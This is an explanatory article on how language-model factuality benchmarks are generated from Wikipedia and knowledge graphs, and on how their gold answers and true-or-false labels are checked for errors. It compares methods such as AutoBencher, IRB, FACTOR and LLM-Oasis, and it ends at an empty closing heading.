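# How automatically generated factuality benchmarks are checked for accuracy

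## What a generated factuality benchmark is, and the ways an item can be wrong

A factuality benchmark is a set of test items that measures how often a language model gets facts right. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers factual questions by drawing on that text. Each item consists of a prompt and a gold answer, which is the answer counted as correct. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which its reply agrees with the gold answer. People wrote the early benchmarks, but language models now write many of the items, usually from a Wikipedia article. Because these models make mistakes, some gold answers may be wrong.

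*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factuality with respect to a given text, such as a financial report that the model has to analyse, from factuality with respect to the world. The second sense needs a standard of truth outside the model. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. *HalluLens* does not call this a hallucination, because the answer is consistent with the training text, but the answer has been false since the Paris games of 2024.

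### Two kinds of item

One kind of item is a question with a short answer. For example, WikiWebFacts, a Russian-language benchmark that *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes, includes the question "Which city gave the jalapeño pepper its name?", with Xalapa as the gold answer. Short answers are easier to check than the long replies models often write, which can contain dozens of factual claims that each need their own check. For that reason, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that people wrote for OpenAI. It is still unknown whether a model that does well on such questions is also reliable over a long reply.

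The other kind is a statement labeled true or false. In *Truth or Mirage?*, Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 extract claims from Wikipedia passages and then falsify one claim in each passage. For example, GPT-4 changed the true claim that Brazil contains 60% of the Amazon rainforest to "The majority of the forest is contained within Peru." Some benchmarks add a third label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

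Scoring a model on either kind of item involves two easily confused judgments: whether the gold answer is right, and whether the model's reply matches it. For short answers, a second language model usually does the matching, marking each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revision of SimpleQA, handled the two separately. It removed or corrected faulty items, and it also rewrote the instructions to the grading model. One question that had been difficult to grade asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The gold answer is 200, and a model had replied 180. Whether 180 is close enough is a grading question that clearer instructions can settle.

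Clearer instructions don't help when the gold answer is false, because even a perfect grader will always mark the true reply wrong. The grader's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the items are accurate. Bang and colleagues found that their grading model judged correctness accurately in about 96% of cases, but they still had to examine the gold answers in a separate analysis.

### How builders came to generate items

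This line of work began with FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark written by people. Annotators altered sentences from Wikipedia to make 185,445 claims, and annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduced FACTOR, a method in which a language model writes the false versions instead of people. In AutoBencher (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), a model writes both the question and the answer from Wikipedia articles that the tested models cannot see. Some benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have no fixed contents. HalluLens writes 5,000 new Wikipedia questions for each evaluation, and IRB, a program by Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), produces a fresh set on demand. Others from those years mix human and machine work. In FACTS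 Search, one part of the FACTS suite, people wrote 328 of the 1,884 questions and automatic procedures generated the rest. Three human raters then judged every question and answer.

The most obvious reason for the change is cost. FEVER took a team of 50 annotators, while Do and colleagues generated 1,838 questions in 16 hours for about $18. That price covers only writing the questions, not having people review them.

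Benchmarks can also leak, because once one is online, its questions tend to end up in the training text of later models, and a high score may then reflect memory of the test. Generating new questions for each evaluation prevents this, but then nobody can vet every gold answer in advance, so a builder can only check samples and trust the procedure. Bang and colleagues report that scores on their regenerated questions vary little, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point over three runs. This is reassuring about the ranking of models, but it isn't evidence that the gold answers are right, because a procedure with a constant error rate would give equally steady scores.

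An item can also be wrong because its answer has gone out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) selected questions from five popular benchmarks whose answers change over time, and compared the gold answers with what a web search returned in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the gold answers no longer matched. These figures apply only to the time-sensitive questions, and they are rough because the search was automatic and human reviewers judged its results accurate in about 90% of the cases they checked. A program that can rewrite its questions from a newer copy of Wikipedia therefore has an advantage over a fixed list.

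Benchmarks written by people also contain faulty items. Haas and colleagues went through 1,218 human-written SimpleQA questions that had survived their earlier filters and dropped 145 (about 12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. Those filters had favoured hard questions, so the share for SimpleQA as a whole may well be lower.

Wikipedia became the usual source material for several reasons. Anyone may copy it. Scirè and colleagues chose it for its range of topics and frequent revisions, and Do and colleagues for its footnotes, which link sentences to documents that human editors selected as evidence. The most commonly cited reason is that Wikipedia is probably in the training text of every large model. If a fact was in the tested model's training text, a wrong answer points to a failure to learn or recall it, rather than a lack of exposure to it. For this reason,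 Cheng and colleagues required every answer in their test of memory to be supported by Wikipedia, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) drew its facts from Wikipedia pages for a similar reason.

This last advantage has a drawback. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, note that Wikipedia is used both to train models and to supply gold answers. A mistake in an article can therefore end up in both the tested model's training data and the gold answers, and the model is then marked correct for repeating it.

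### Sources, retrieval and entailment

An item's grounding source is the text or database it is written from or checked against. Besides Wikipedia passages, builders use knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as a triplet of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (*The Sopranos*, creator, David Chase). The tail of one triplet can be the head of another, so a program can chain facts into a question that no single entry answers. Cheng and colleagues generated one that asks for the earliest released film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. The gold answer is *Grave of the Vampire*.

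Retrieval means searching a collection of documents, or the web, for passages relevant to a question and giving them to whoever must answer it. In a test of memory, the model answers without retrieval, or "closed-book". Builders also use retrieval on their own items to look for evidence missing from the grounding source.

Whether a passage supports a claim is a question of entailment. Researchers call the passage the premise and the claim the hypothesis, and they allow three verdicts. The premise entails the hypothesis if a reader who accepts the premise has good reason to accept the hypothesis. It contradicts the hypothesis if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise, it is neutral. Contradiction and neutrality are easy to confuse. For example, a Wikipedia sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer is neutral toward the claim "Shakira is Canadian," because a person can hold two citizenships.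 Thorne and colleagues told their annotators not to treat the sentence as a refutation, so the claim should get the label for insufficient information.

Entailment is a relation between two texts, so a claim can follow from a passage and still be false if the passage is false. An item therefore needs more than support from its source to be correct.

### Six ways an item can fail

The source may not support the gold answer. A passage in the data of Scirè and colleagues discussed what would follow *if* interest rates were the main motive for foreign investment. GPT-4 omitted the "if" and extracted the claim that interest rates motivate international investment. Anyone who compares the claim with the passage can see the mistake.

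Checking an item against its source passage does not catch errors in the source itself. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but Semnani and colleagues found a Wikipedia table that dates the creation of the title 23 years earlier, to the year of his birth. A question written from that table would have a gold answer that matches the source but is wrong. How to judge a model that repeats the table's date depends on what the benchmark measures. Under the definitions in *HalluLens*, the answer is not a hallucination if the table was in the model's training text, but in a test of factuality it is an error.

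A question may have more than one correct answer. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking in which year the Ming emperor Zhu Qizhen took the throne. He did so twice, in 1435 and 1457. A gold answer of 1435 would be true and supported by the source, but a model that answered 1457 would be wrongly marked incorrect. Showing that an answer is correct therefore doesn't show that it is the only correct one, and Cheng and colleagues had their raters judge the two points separately.

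An answer can also be right when the item is written and later go out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the gold answer to a question about the world's most populous country, but Jiang and colleagues point out that the correct answer is now India. To avoid this problem, He and colleagues exclude questions such as who is currently president of a country. Cheng and colleagues allow such questions if the wording fixes the date, as in a question about the US president in 1995.

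Some items are unclear without the page they came from. "David Beckham was with United" is clear to someone who has just read about a footballer at Manchester United, but "United" could refer to many other things, including an airline. "Sons of Anarchy premiered" lacks a date, a place and a channel, so it is hard to say what would refute it. People wrote both claims for FEVER, where annotators flagged 6.63% of claims as too vague or ambiguous to keep. A language model that writes items from a passage can make the same mistake, because it has context that the tested model will lack. Li and colleagues therefore require that a question be answerable without the document.

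The last kind of error, which affects only true-or-false items, is that a statement labelled false may be true. GPT-4 was asked to falsify the claim that Michael Ausiello authored an exclusive piece, and it changed "authored" to "wrote". In another case, it changed a statement that Washington's winters are "milder" than New York's to say that they are "warmer". Neither change altered the meaning, so a model that correctly judges either altered statement true gets no credit. Scirè and colleagues found these cases when linguists reviewed a sample.

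A label error is a gold answer or label that is false, or that is only one of several correct answers. A defect is anything that makes an item unfit for use, including a label error. The Beckham claim may be entirely true, but its wording is a defect.

These errors also need different checks. A groundedness check, which tests whether the grounding source supports the gold answer, can expose the lost "if" in the claim about interest rates. Comparing the altered statement with the original can show that "wrote" does not contradict "authored". Such comparisons can miss the errors in the table of dukes, the second accession and the change in population, because the evidence against the gold answer is in another document. Finding that evidence takes a retrieval-based check, which tests the item against the results of a fresh search. Both kinds of check may miss vague wording, and a checker who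 has the source page at hand can easily overlook it. Thorne and colleagues observed that their annotators had little trouble resolving names like "United" because they knew which page the claim was about.

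## Writing questions and answers from a source text

The simplest way to generate an item is to give a language model a text and ask it for a question and an answer. Other methods leave the model fewer decisions. Some have a model rewrite or discard weak questions, some use fixed rules to choose the answer, and some replace the model entirely with a program that fills templates from a database. Each method prevents some errors and makes others more likely.

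### A writer that can see the article

AutoBencher gives the writing model Wikipedia articles that the tested models never see. Li and colleagues express this as

(*q*, *a*) ~ LM(*I*, *c*)

Here *c* is a short description of a topic, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution", and *I* is the "privileged information", the articles that Wikipedia's search returns for *c*. The writing model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, uses both to produce a question *q* and a gold answer *a*, but a tested model receives only *q*. The sign ~ means that the pair is sampled from the model's possible outputs, so the same articles can yield many different pairs.

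A model that writes questions and answers from memory can only use facts it recalls, correctly or not. If it recalls a fact correctly, other models of similar strength probably can too, and if it recalls it incorrectly, the gold answer is wrong. A model that is given a source article only has to find a fact in it and write a question about it, while the tested model has to recall the fact. The first model can therefore write questions that it could not answer without the article.

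To measure the effect of using source articles, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write economics questions without them. The strongest models answered essentially all of these questions correctly, and the median model scored 95%. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions with the articles, the best of 17 models scored about 68%. A later version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 62% on those questions.

The writing model can also get its advantage from sources other than a text. For mathematics questions, it writes a short program along with each question, and the program's output becomes the gold answer. Li and colleagues also suggest giving the writing model more computing time, or using tasks that are easier in one direction than the other. For example, coming across an obscure fact while browsing the web is easier than finding that fact on request.

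The articles make a gold answer more likely to be true, but they don't guarantee that it fits the question. One published item asks "What major advantage did Fordism bring to industrial production?", and the gold answer is that it reduced the manpower a factory needed. That is true, but a model could reasonably name cheaper goods or faster production instead. Another item asks for a carbon isotope ratio "below normal", but its gold answer, "2.0 to 2.5% below normal", is a difference rather than a ratio. The question reads as if the writer had taken a sentence from the article and replaced the number with "what".

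Faults like these can make a benchmark look harder than it is. Li and colleagues asked people to write questions on the topics AutoBencher had chosen, and gave them access to Wikipedia, as AutoBencher had. The best model got 13% of the human-written economics questions wrong, compared with 32% of the machine-written ones. Error rates were also higher on the machine-written questions in history and science. Those questions may have been about more obscure facts. But the human writers also had instructions to cover as many correct responses as possible when a question was open-ended, and the Fordism item lacks that coverage. Error rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

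### Rewriting questions that lean on their source

Some of these faults can be repaired after a question is written. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions that the company Artificial Analysis built to test what models know without search. The questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Their sources are official documentation and other well-recognized publications, in their most recent versions where possible. An agent that runs on GPT-5 writes questions from these texts, then revises or removes the weak ones.

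A question must be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer, and it must have a single correct answer that is short and exact, such as a name or a date. It also must not depend on having read a particular document, except in fields like law, where knowing the text of a provision is part of knowing the subject.

In one published revision, the draft "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had many correct answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Another draft asked what error appears "in the example of super.prop", which makes sense only to someone who can see the example. The revision asks what type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. The agent dropped drafts it could not fix. One asked when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, which tests knowledge of the document rather than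 of Python.

Revision can also introduce errors, because an added detail may be false. If the agent had added the wrong year to the vague Privy Council question, no case would have matched it.

The agent then filters the questions for similarity, difficulty and ambiguity. It judges difficulty by trying each question on models from several companies. None of these filters tests whether the gold answers are true, so the accuracy of those answers depends mainly on the quality of the sources and how faithfully GPT-5 represents them. Jackson and colleagues mention human review and validation only in passing.

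Without the sources, GPT-5 could not answer most of the questions it had written. It and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at launch, at 39%, which was low partly because of the difficulty filter. By October 2026 some questions had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 without them. Most models score lower on the new version only because those questions were removed. Version 1.1 is one of nine tests in the company's overall ranking of models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

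### From a footnoted sentence to a question

IRB, which Do and colleagues released in February 2026, controls how questions and answers are written instead of correcting them afterwards. It starts from Wikipedia sentences with footnotes and uses fixed rules to select which part of a sentence becomes the answer.

One published question, for example, asks for the largest gas supplier in "a specific region" where there were heating shortages and isolated cases of hypothermia during the 2025 Moldovan energy crisis. A further clue is that "roughly 9 months ago" the company cut off gas to several buildings of the Moldovan authorities, including some in the city of Bender. The gold answer is Tiraspoltransgaz, and the unnamed region is Transnistria, a breakaway territory in eastern Moldova.

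The program collects footnoted sentences and keeps those with a subject, a predicate and an object, which removes section titles and other fragments. It then cuts each sentence at its footnotes, since different footnotes may support different claims. In one example from the program's instructions, a sentence about Cristiano Ronaldo has one footnote after a claim about the Ballon d'Or and another after a claim about the FIFA World Player of the Year award. The sentence becomes two claims, each with its own supporting documents.

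A claim cut out of its paragraph may contain an unexplained "he" or lack a date, so a language model rewrites it to stand alone, using the article's title, its opening summary and the neighbouring sentences. The detail in the gas question that the crisis followed the end of Russian gas supplies in December 2024 was probably added at this step. The model can also add too little. It is instructed to clarify vague names, but the model answer in the Ronaldo example still reads "became United's first Ballon d'Or winner since Best in 1968", using the same name, "United", that was unclear in FEVER. The program then discards any claim that is not supported by at least one of its footnoted documents.

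The model next turns the claims into a small knowledge graph. For the gas question, the graph would need a triplet such as (Tiraspoltransgaz, largest gas supplier in, Transnistria). The program accepts a graph only if it contains a large enough share of the words in the claims. This check catches missing words, but a graph with the right words in the wrong relations would pass.

This step can lose the meaning of a sentence even when it keeps the words. In one example from the instructions, a US court ruled that a person had exceeded his authority by imposing tariffs. The graph puts the court and the person in one triplet and the tariffs in another, and the resulting draft question begins "Who was ruled by the United States Court of International Trade". Do and colleagues reviewed a sample of finished items and traced most of the malformed questions to this step.

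**Hiding the answer.** The program hides the first triplet head that meets several conditions. It must be a named entity that appears in every claim of the fact, it must refer to one thing rather than two joined by "and", and its text must not appear inside another node. It must also be the only node that fills its place in each of its relations. This last condition helps make the answer unique, but only within a graph built from a single sentence. The graph for "a film that premiered at Cannes" may contain one film, although the festival showed many, so a language model later judges from general knowledge whether the finished question has only one answer.

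**Combining two facts.** Hiding one node gives a single-hop question. For a two-hop question, the program looks for two graphs where the node hidden in one is visible in the other. In the gas example, one graph would describe the winter in Transnistria, with the region hidden, and the other would describe the company that supplies Transnistria. The combined question replaces the region's name with a description of its winter, so a reader has to identify the region before the company.

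The published question is intended to require two steps, but it also mentions Bender and the Moldovan authorities, so a reader could search for the company that cut off their gas without ever identifying the region. The gold answer would still be right, but the label "two-hop" would overstate how much reasoning the question requires.

**Disguising the details.** Fixed rules then reword some of the remaining nodes so that a search for the exact words won't find the source. "Cristiano Ronaldo" becomes "C. Ronaldo", and 30 November 2024 becomes "9 months ago", counted from 29 September 2025. A question with a relative date is correct only if the tested model has the date to count from, so Do and colleagues put it in the prompt. Reusing the question with a different date makes it incorrect.

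The program makes false-premise questions by using similar rules to change a node into something incorrect. It may give a person a random surname, shift a date, or swap one country for another. One such question is which geological formation in Peru contains fossils of *Sinoeocrinus lui*, and the gold answer is "False premise question". The method relies on the random replacement making the premise false, which is likely but not certain when a country is swapped.

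A language model writes the question one triplet at a time. In an example from the instructions, the model starts with "What event occurred on 2 January 2023?" and adds a time of day, then a nearby location, then that location's city and state. A final prompt is used to improve the grammar, with instructions to keep every clause that a reasoning step depends on.

Do and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to generate 1,838 questions from 2,000 recent Wikipedia articles for about $18, or about one cent per question. That is less than one question per article, even though a single fact can produce up to three. The run took 16 hours, partly because the program sent its requests one after another. Of the 1,000 questions they kept for testing, about 74% are single-hop, 20% have a false premise and only 6% are two-hop. Two-hop questions are probably rare because they require two facts that share a suitable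 name.

*WildGraphBench* (2026) uses the number of references behind a Wikipedia statement to decide what kind of question a model should write. A statement with one reference leads to a single-fact question, and a statement with two or more may lead to a multi-fact question. For a third kind, the model writes a question about a section after seeing only the article's title and section headings, and the expected answer is the section's factual content. This prevents the question from copying Wikipedia's wording, but the question may not match what the section covers, since the model hasn't read it.

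### Making a simple question harder

The FACTS Search benchmark, from December 2025, tests models that can use a search engine, so its questions need to be difficult even with search. People wrote some of the questions, and Cheng and colleagues generated the rest using three automatic methods.

The first recipe, Wiki Two-Hop, produced 932 questions, about half of the benchmark. It starts with a simple question and answer from the opening summary of a Wikipedia article on a little-known subject. The program then replaces the subject's name with a description from Google's knowledge graph. In Cheng and colleagues' example, "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" becomes a question about the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse".

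The gold answer doesn't change, so the new question is correct only if the description fits nobody else. A family relationship or job title may fit several people. The Lennon example fails because Ono had two husbands before him. A published item avoids the problem by identifying a drug by its number in the DrugBank database, which belongs to only one drug, and asking in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave it a certain designation.

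The Gemini models of the time scored 30% on these questions without search and 38% with it. The small gain from search suggests that the second step is difficult to look up, but ambiguous descriptions could also explain it.

The second method, Wiki Multi-Doc, supplied 268 questions, each based on more than one article. The program picks a starting article, ranks others by their similarity to it, and keeps those in the middle of the ranking, because near-duplicates add nothing and unrelated articles lead to forced connections. Gemini then writes a question that needs the starting article and at least one other. Another model discards questions that can't be understood on their own or whose answers the articles don't support, and a difficulty filter removes those that Gemini can answer with ordinary web search.

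One question from this recipe asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, and the gold answer is 5821. A model has to identify a British, a Moroccan and a Danish boxer from their results at the Games and find when each was born. A mistake in any of the three identities, the three birth years or the addition makes the gold answer wrong. The total does not show where a mistake lies, so a person checking the item has to redo all of it.

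The third recipe, KG Hops, supplied 356 questions and took their answers directly from Google's knowledge graph. The program starts with common queries, such as which films an actor appeared in, then chains them and adds operations such as taking a maximum. For example, combining an actor's films with their release dates produces a question about when the actor's first film was released.

Questions about the first, the largest or the total require a graph that is complete as well as correct. If an actor's earliest film is missing from the graph, the program will return the second one, even though every triplet it used is true. The recipes can't detect these errors, so human raters have to look for them.

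### Questions built by rule

A program can also write the whole question from a knowledge graph. HalluHunter, the program in *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024), takes triplets from Wikidata, a public database with over 100 million entries, without using a model to choose the fact or the answer. For example, it applies grammatical rules to the relation in (Napoleon, native language, Corsican) to produce "What is the native language of Napoleon?"

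For open questions, the program accepts a triplet only if its head has a single entry for that relation. China has many entries under "city" but one under "capital", so the program writes a question about the capital. When a question chains several relations, the program has to follow every branch. To ask where Michelle Obama's child studied, it looks up all her children and all their schools, and keeps the question only if there is one answer.

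The rule depends on the graph being complete. If Wikidata lists only one of a person's two universities, a question about where that person studied will pass. The program can also ask where Michelle Obama's spouse was educated, with Harvard as the gold answer and UCLA, Stanford and MIT as the other options. This works as a multiple-choice question, but an open version would have several correct answers because Barack Obama also attended Occidental College and Columbia.

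Templates make it easy to produce questions in bulk. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that follows random paths through part of Wikidata. The program produced about 10 million questions for each path length, up to four steps. People prepared and reviewed more than 400 candidate templates, and the program assigns one to each of 822 relations.

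One of its examples asks for the birthplace of the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship. The gold answer is Bordères, the birthplace of François Bayrou, who was French prime minister until September 2025, so the answer is out of date. The country is also ambiguous, because Curie was born a Russian subject and became French through marriage. Longer chains give more opportunities for such problems.

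*Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) lists other known risks of generating questions from graphs, including questions that reveal their own answer and questions that don't match the path they came from. Do and colleagues give an example of a question that reveals its answer, which asks what sport "the Olympic Swimmer Michael Phelps" was known for. Some builders consult a second source before writing questions. *DRBENCHER* (2026) checks each fact it plans to use as a clue against the corresponding Wikipedia article. This can catch a wrong entry but may not catch a missing one.

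### Control, variety and typical faults

The methods differ in how much a builder can determine in advance, and in how varied the questions can be.

| Method | What determines the gold answer | Variety | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher, by Li and colleagues | The writing model picks a fact from an article | Any fact and any phrasing | Several answers fit the question |
| AA-Omniscience, by Jackson and colleagues | The writing model, limited to short, exact answers | Many topics, one format | Context from the source is missing |
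| IRB, by Do and colleagues | Rules pick a name from a footnoted sentence | Mostly names, in three question types | Meaning is lost in the graph |
| Wiki Two-Hop, by Cheng and colleagues | The original, simpler question | Any subject with a usable description | The description fits several things |
| HalluHunter, in *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* | An entry in the database | Only relations in the database | Missing entries hide other answers |

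The last column is based on published examples and how each method works. The methods use different sources, topics and writing models, so the column does not rank them by error rate.

One paper, *Identifying the Achilles' Heel*, directly compares rules with a model for writing questions. Three annotators judged 200 questions that ChatGPT had written from triplets and found that 26 did not meet the requirements. Of the questions written by rule, 98.5% kept the intended meaning, but 48 contained grammatical errors. The ChatGPT version dates from 2023, and current models would probably follow such instructions more reliably. The comparison measured whether each question matched its triplet, not whether the triplet was true.

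HalluHunter ended up combining the two approaches. An automatic grammar checker rejected about half of the questions, many of them unnecessarily. When ChatGPT rephrased the questions instead, it corrected all 48 errors and made the wording more varied. IRB similarly uses rules to choose the answer and a model to write the sentence. This division seems sensible because a clumsy sentence is easier to notice than a wrong answer. However, a model can change a question's meaning when rephrasing it, so the final wording still needs a check.

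When a model chooses the facts, the benchmark may also favour related models. Jackson and colleagues, who used GPT-5, acknowledge that its phrasing may suit other GPT-5 models and propose using several writer models in future. Li and colleagues tested for this by replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer. The relative ranking of the GPT and Claude models stayed the same, but the best model's error rate in economics rose from 32% to 59%. Because the writer also proposes the topics in AutoBencher, some of that increase may come from different topics rather than harder or less accurate questions.

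## Writing false statements and confirming that they are false

Builders of true-or-false benchmarks usually have a language model create false statements by changing true ones. A checker can confirm a true statement by finding one reliable source that supports it, but confirming a false one requires showing that the change made it false.

Changing a true sentence doesn't always make it false. The new sentence may mean the same as the old one, as when GPT-4 replaced "authored" with "wrote". Both sentences may also be true. To teach a model to write false sentences, Muhlgay and colleagues gave it an example about the Madonna song "Sorry", which had numerous remixes. The true sentence credits the Pet Shop Boys with one of them, and a supposedly false version credits Depeche Mode, but both bands could have made a remix. IRB's false-premise questions could have the same problem. Another version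 in the Madonna example calls the Pet Shop Boys an "unfamiliar" band, which is too vague to check against any source.

### Contradicted or only unmentioned

A detail added to a sentence may be true even if the source doesn't mention it. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026), a project on checking summaries against documents, uses a sentence saying that a man named Robert escaped to Visegrád with the help of Nicholas, son of Radoslav, who defended him against five attackers. Changing "son" to "father" would make the sentence contradict the source. Bai and colleagues instead added that Nicholas was a renowned swordsman, which the source does not mention. This may well be true, since a man who holds off five attackers could easily be known for his skill.

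Whether the swordsman sentence counts as false depends on the test. Both edits fail a test of whether a document supports a statement, but when the test is whether a statement is true, only the contradicted edit can safely be labelled "false". Bai and colleagues test for support and label unmentioned additions separately, as "extrinsic error". *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which the original passages must contradict an altered claim.

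Scirè and colleagues used both conventions in one project. One of their tests counts a claim as false if the evidence does not support it, but their claim-checking program returns "true" when the passages it retrieves neither support nor contradict the claim. The program would therefore label the claim about Nicholas's swordsmanship true, although it would be false under the test's rule.

A contradiction shows only that the statement and the source can't both be right. If the source is wrong, an edit meant to make a statement false may accidentally make it true. This could happen with Wikipedia, where researchers have found contradictions even in the material used for FEVEROUS, a fact-checking benchmark.

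### FACTOR: one true sentence and three false ones

Each item in FACTOR, the method that Muhlgay and colleagues introduced, consists of the beginning of a text and four possible next sentences. One is the original, and a model wrote the other three to be false. The tested model doesn't answer a question. Instead, the evaluator calculates how likely the model finds each sentence as a continuation:

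score(*c*) = log *p*(*c* | *t*) / |*c*|

Here *t* is the text so far, *c* is a candidate sentence, *p*(*c* | *t*) is the probability the model gives to *c* after *t*, and |*c*| is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in *c*. Dividing by |*c*| keeps long sentences from scoring lower just because of their length. The model passes if the original sentence has the highest score. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

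The false sentences have to be fluent and close to the original, or a model could reject them for their style. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote them using five error types, first listing the words it would change and then writing the new sentence. One published example is about a man named Donne, who became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982 and, after his term, Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985.

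| Error type | False version | Share in the Wikipedia set |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | He became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1985 | 42.8% |
| Predicate | He declined the position of Chief Justice | 25.4% |
| Circumstance | He became Chief Justice in 1987 | 24.2% |
| Coreference | "She" became Chief Justice | 4.4% |
| Link | He became Chief Justice before completing his term | 3.2% |

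Two automatic filters then removed weak candidates. The first kept a new sentence only if an entailment model assigned a probability above 0.6 that it contradicted the original. Muhlgay and colleagues chose this threshold using 40 hand-labelled samples, on which the filter's precision was 96%. They lowered it to 0.3 for coreference errors because the stricter setting discarded 87.5% of them. The second filter used GPT-2, a small language model, to remove sentences much less probable than the original. Its precision was lower, at 78%.

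Human annotators reviewed 954 of the surviving sentences, from sets based on Wikipedia, Reuters news and answers to expert questions. Between 97.5% and 98.3% were false, depending on the set, and at least 94% were fluent. Only 84% to 87% were self-consistent. A model can reject a sentence that contradicts itself, such as one saying a couple "married in 2010 and divorced in 2009", without knowing anything about the couple.

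These rates are per sentence, and each item contains three sentences meant to be false. In the Wikipedia set, 2.4% of these sentences were not false. If such errors are independent, about 7% of items contain at least one. By the same calculation, about a third of items contain a sentence that contradicts itself.

### LLM-Oasis: one false claim in a paragraph

Scirè and colleagues built LLM-Oasis, a dataset that puts each false claim inside an otherwise true paragraph. They took a five-sentence passage from each of 81,275 of the most visited Wikipedia pages of 2023. For each passage, GPT-4 listed the claims, about eight on average, and altered one of them. It then wrote a paraphrase from the true claims and a nearly identical text that included the altered claim. This produced about 81,000 pairs of true and false texts. GPT-4 did all four steps in a single request because separate requests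 would have cost about four times as much.

Scirè and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the error subtle, without changing names, dates or numbers, or simply adding "not". These restrictions exclude some of the edits that are easiest to verify, such as a wrong year, so GPT-4 may be more likely to substitute a near-synonym. It didn't always follow them. For example, its false claim about the Amazon rainforest replaced Brazil with Peru.

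Five linguists validated 1,750 outputs from each step:

- **Extracting claims:** 96.78% correct
- **Altering a claim:** 98.55% correct
- **Writing the true text:** 90.36% correct
- **Writing the false text:** 89.20% correct

The text-writing steps scored lower partly because GPT-4 left out details. For example, one true text gives the year Boris Yeltsin formed the Russian Armed Forces but not the month. An omission could change a label if a false text left out the altered claim, but Scirè and colleagues report that none of the omissions they found affected a label.

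The 98.55% figure shows only how often GPT-4 changed the meaning of a claim, because the linguists compared each altered claim with the original rather than checking it against the facts. The remaining 1.45% would amount to about 1,200 of the 81,275 altered claims. Most labels in LLM-Oasis are silver answers, which a model produced and nobody has confirmed. Scirè and colleagues recommend using the data with these labels to develop fact-checking systems, not to benchmark them. For benchmarking, they made a set of about 2,000 items that none of the linguists had marked as faulty.

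### ReFACT: science answers with a low pass rate

Human reviewers rejected far more of the generated answers in *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025), a science benchmark. It uses highly rated questions and answers from r/AskScience, a moderated Reddit forum. Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight Google model, falsified the answers by negating a sentence or replacing a technical term. In the final batch of 400, reviewers found only 58% of the negations and 57% of the replacements both plausible and false. The published benchmark contains 1,001 items, all of which passed this check.

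To pass, an altered answer had to contradict scientific consensus, be coherent, fit the context and have its error tagged in the right place. A false answer could fail on one of the other criteria, so not all the failures are label errors.

The task was also difficult. For negations, Gemma had to make a sentence false without contradicting the rest of the paragraph, which is hard in an explanation because the other sentences usually support the one being negated. For replacements, one example in the instructions changes "mirror neurons" to "echo neurons". "Echo neurons" is not a standard term, so a reader could take it as another name for the same cells. Wang and colleagues used an entailment model to remove synonyms, but an invented term is hard to classify as either a synonym or an error.

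The annotators often disagreed. On 100 answers that three of them all judged, pairs of annotators agreed 72.56% of the time, compared with about 51% if each had accepted 58% of the answers at random. The original answers add to the uncertainty, since a popular Reddit answer can be wrong, and negating a wrong sentence may make it right.

### InFi-Check: choosing the error in advance

Bai and colleagues tried to control the errors more tightly. A model first summarises a news or Wikipedia article and finds the sentences that support each part of the summary. Three models vote on whether the support is sufficient, and the strongest of the three rewrites any sentence that fails. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then receives a specific error type, plans the change, explains it and writes the false version. The nine strategies for introducing errors cover FACTOR's five error types and extrinsic errors.

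One strategy is to restate a forecast as fact. In the published example, a forecast that US cinemas should still take $9 billion in 2023 becomes a statement that they did. The source article doesn't support that statement, so it is a valid error in a test of whether statements are supported by their source. But if the forecast came true, the statement is true, and a benchmark of world knowledge would be wrong to label it false.

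Annotators with graduate degrees reviewed 100 of the 15,660 training items and found no problems in 78. Most of the problems were in the summaries or the supporting evidence, but three items labelled as errors were fully supported. Bai and colleagues count the inserted errors as valid in 95% of the sample.

The paper describes its separate test set of 519 items as manually verified, but GPT-4.1 did the filtering. It checked for each kind of fault separately and kept only items that passed every check. Three people then reviewed 140 of the items. All 120 with an inserted error were correctly labelled, but 2 of the 20 labelled error-free contained a mistake. If that 10% error rate held for all 252 items labelled error-free in the test set, about 25 labels would be wrong, although 20 items are too few for a reliable estimate.

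### What happens without a human check

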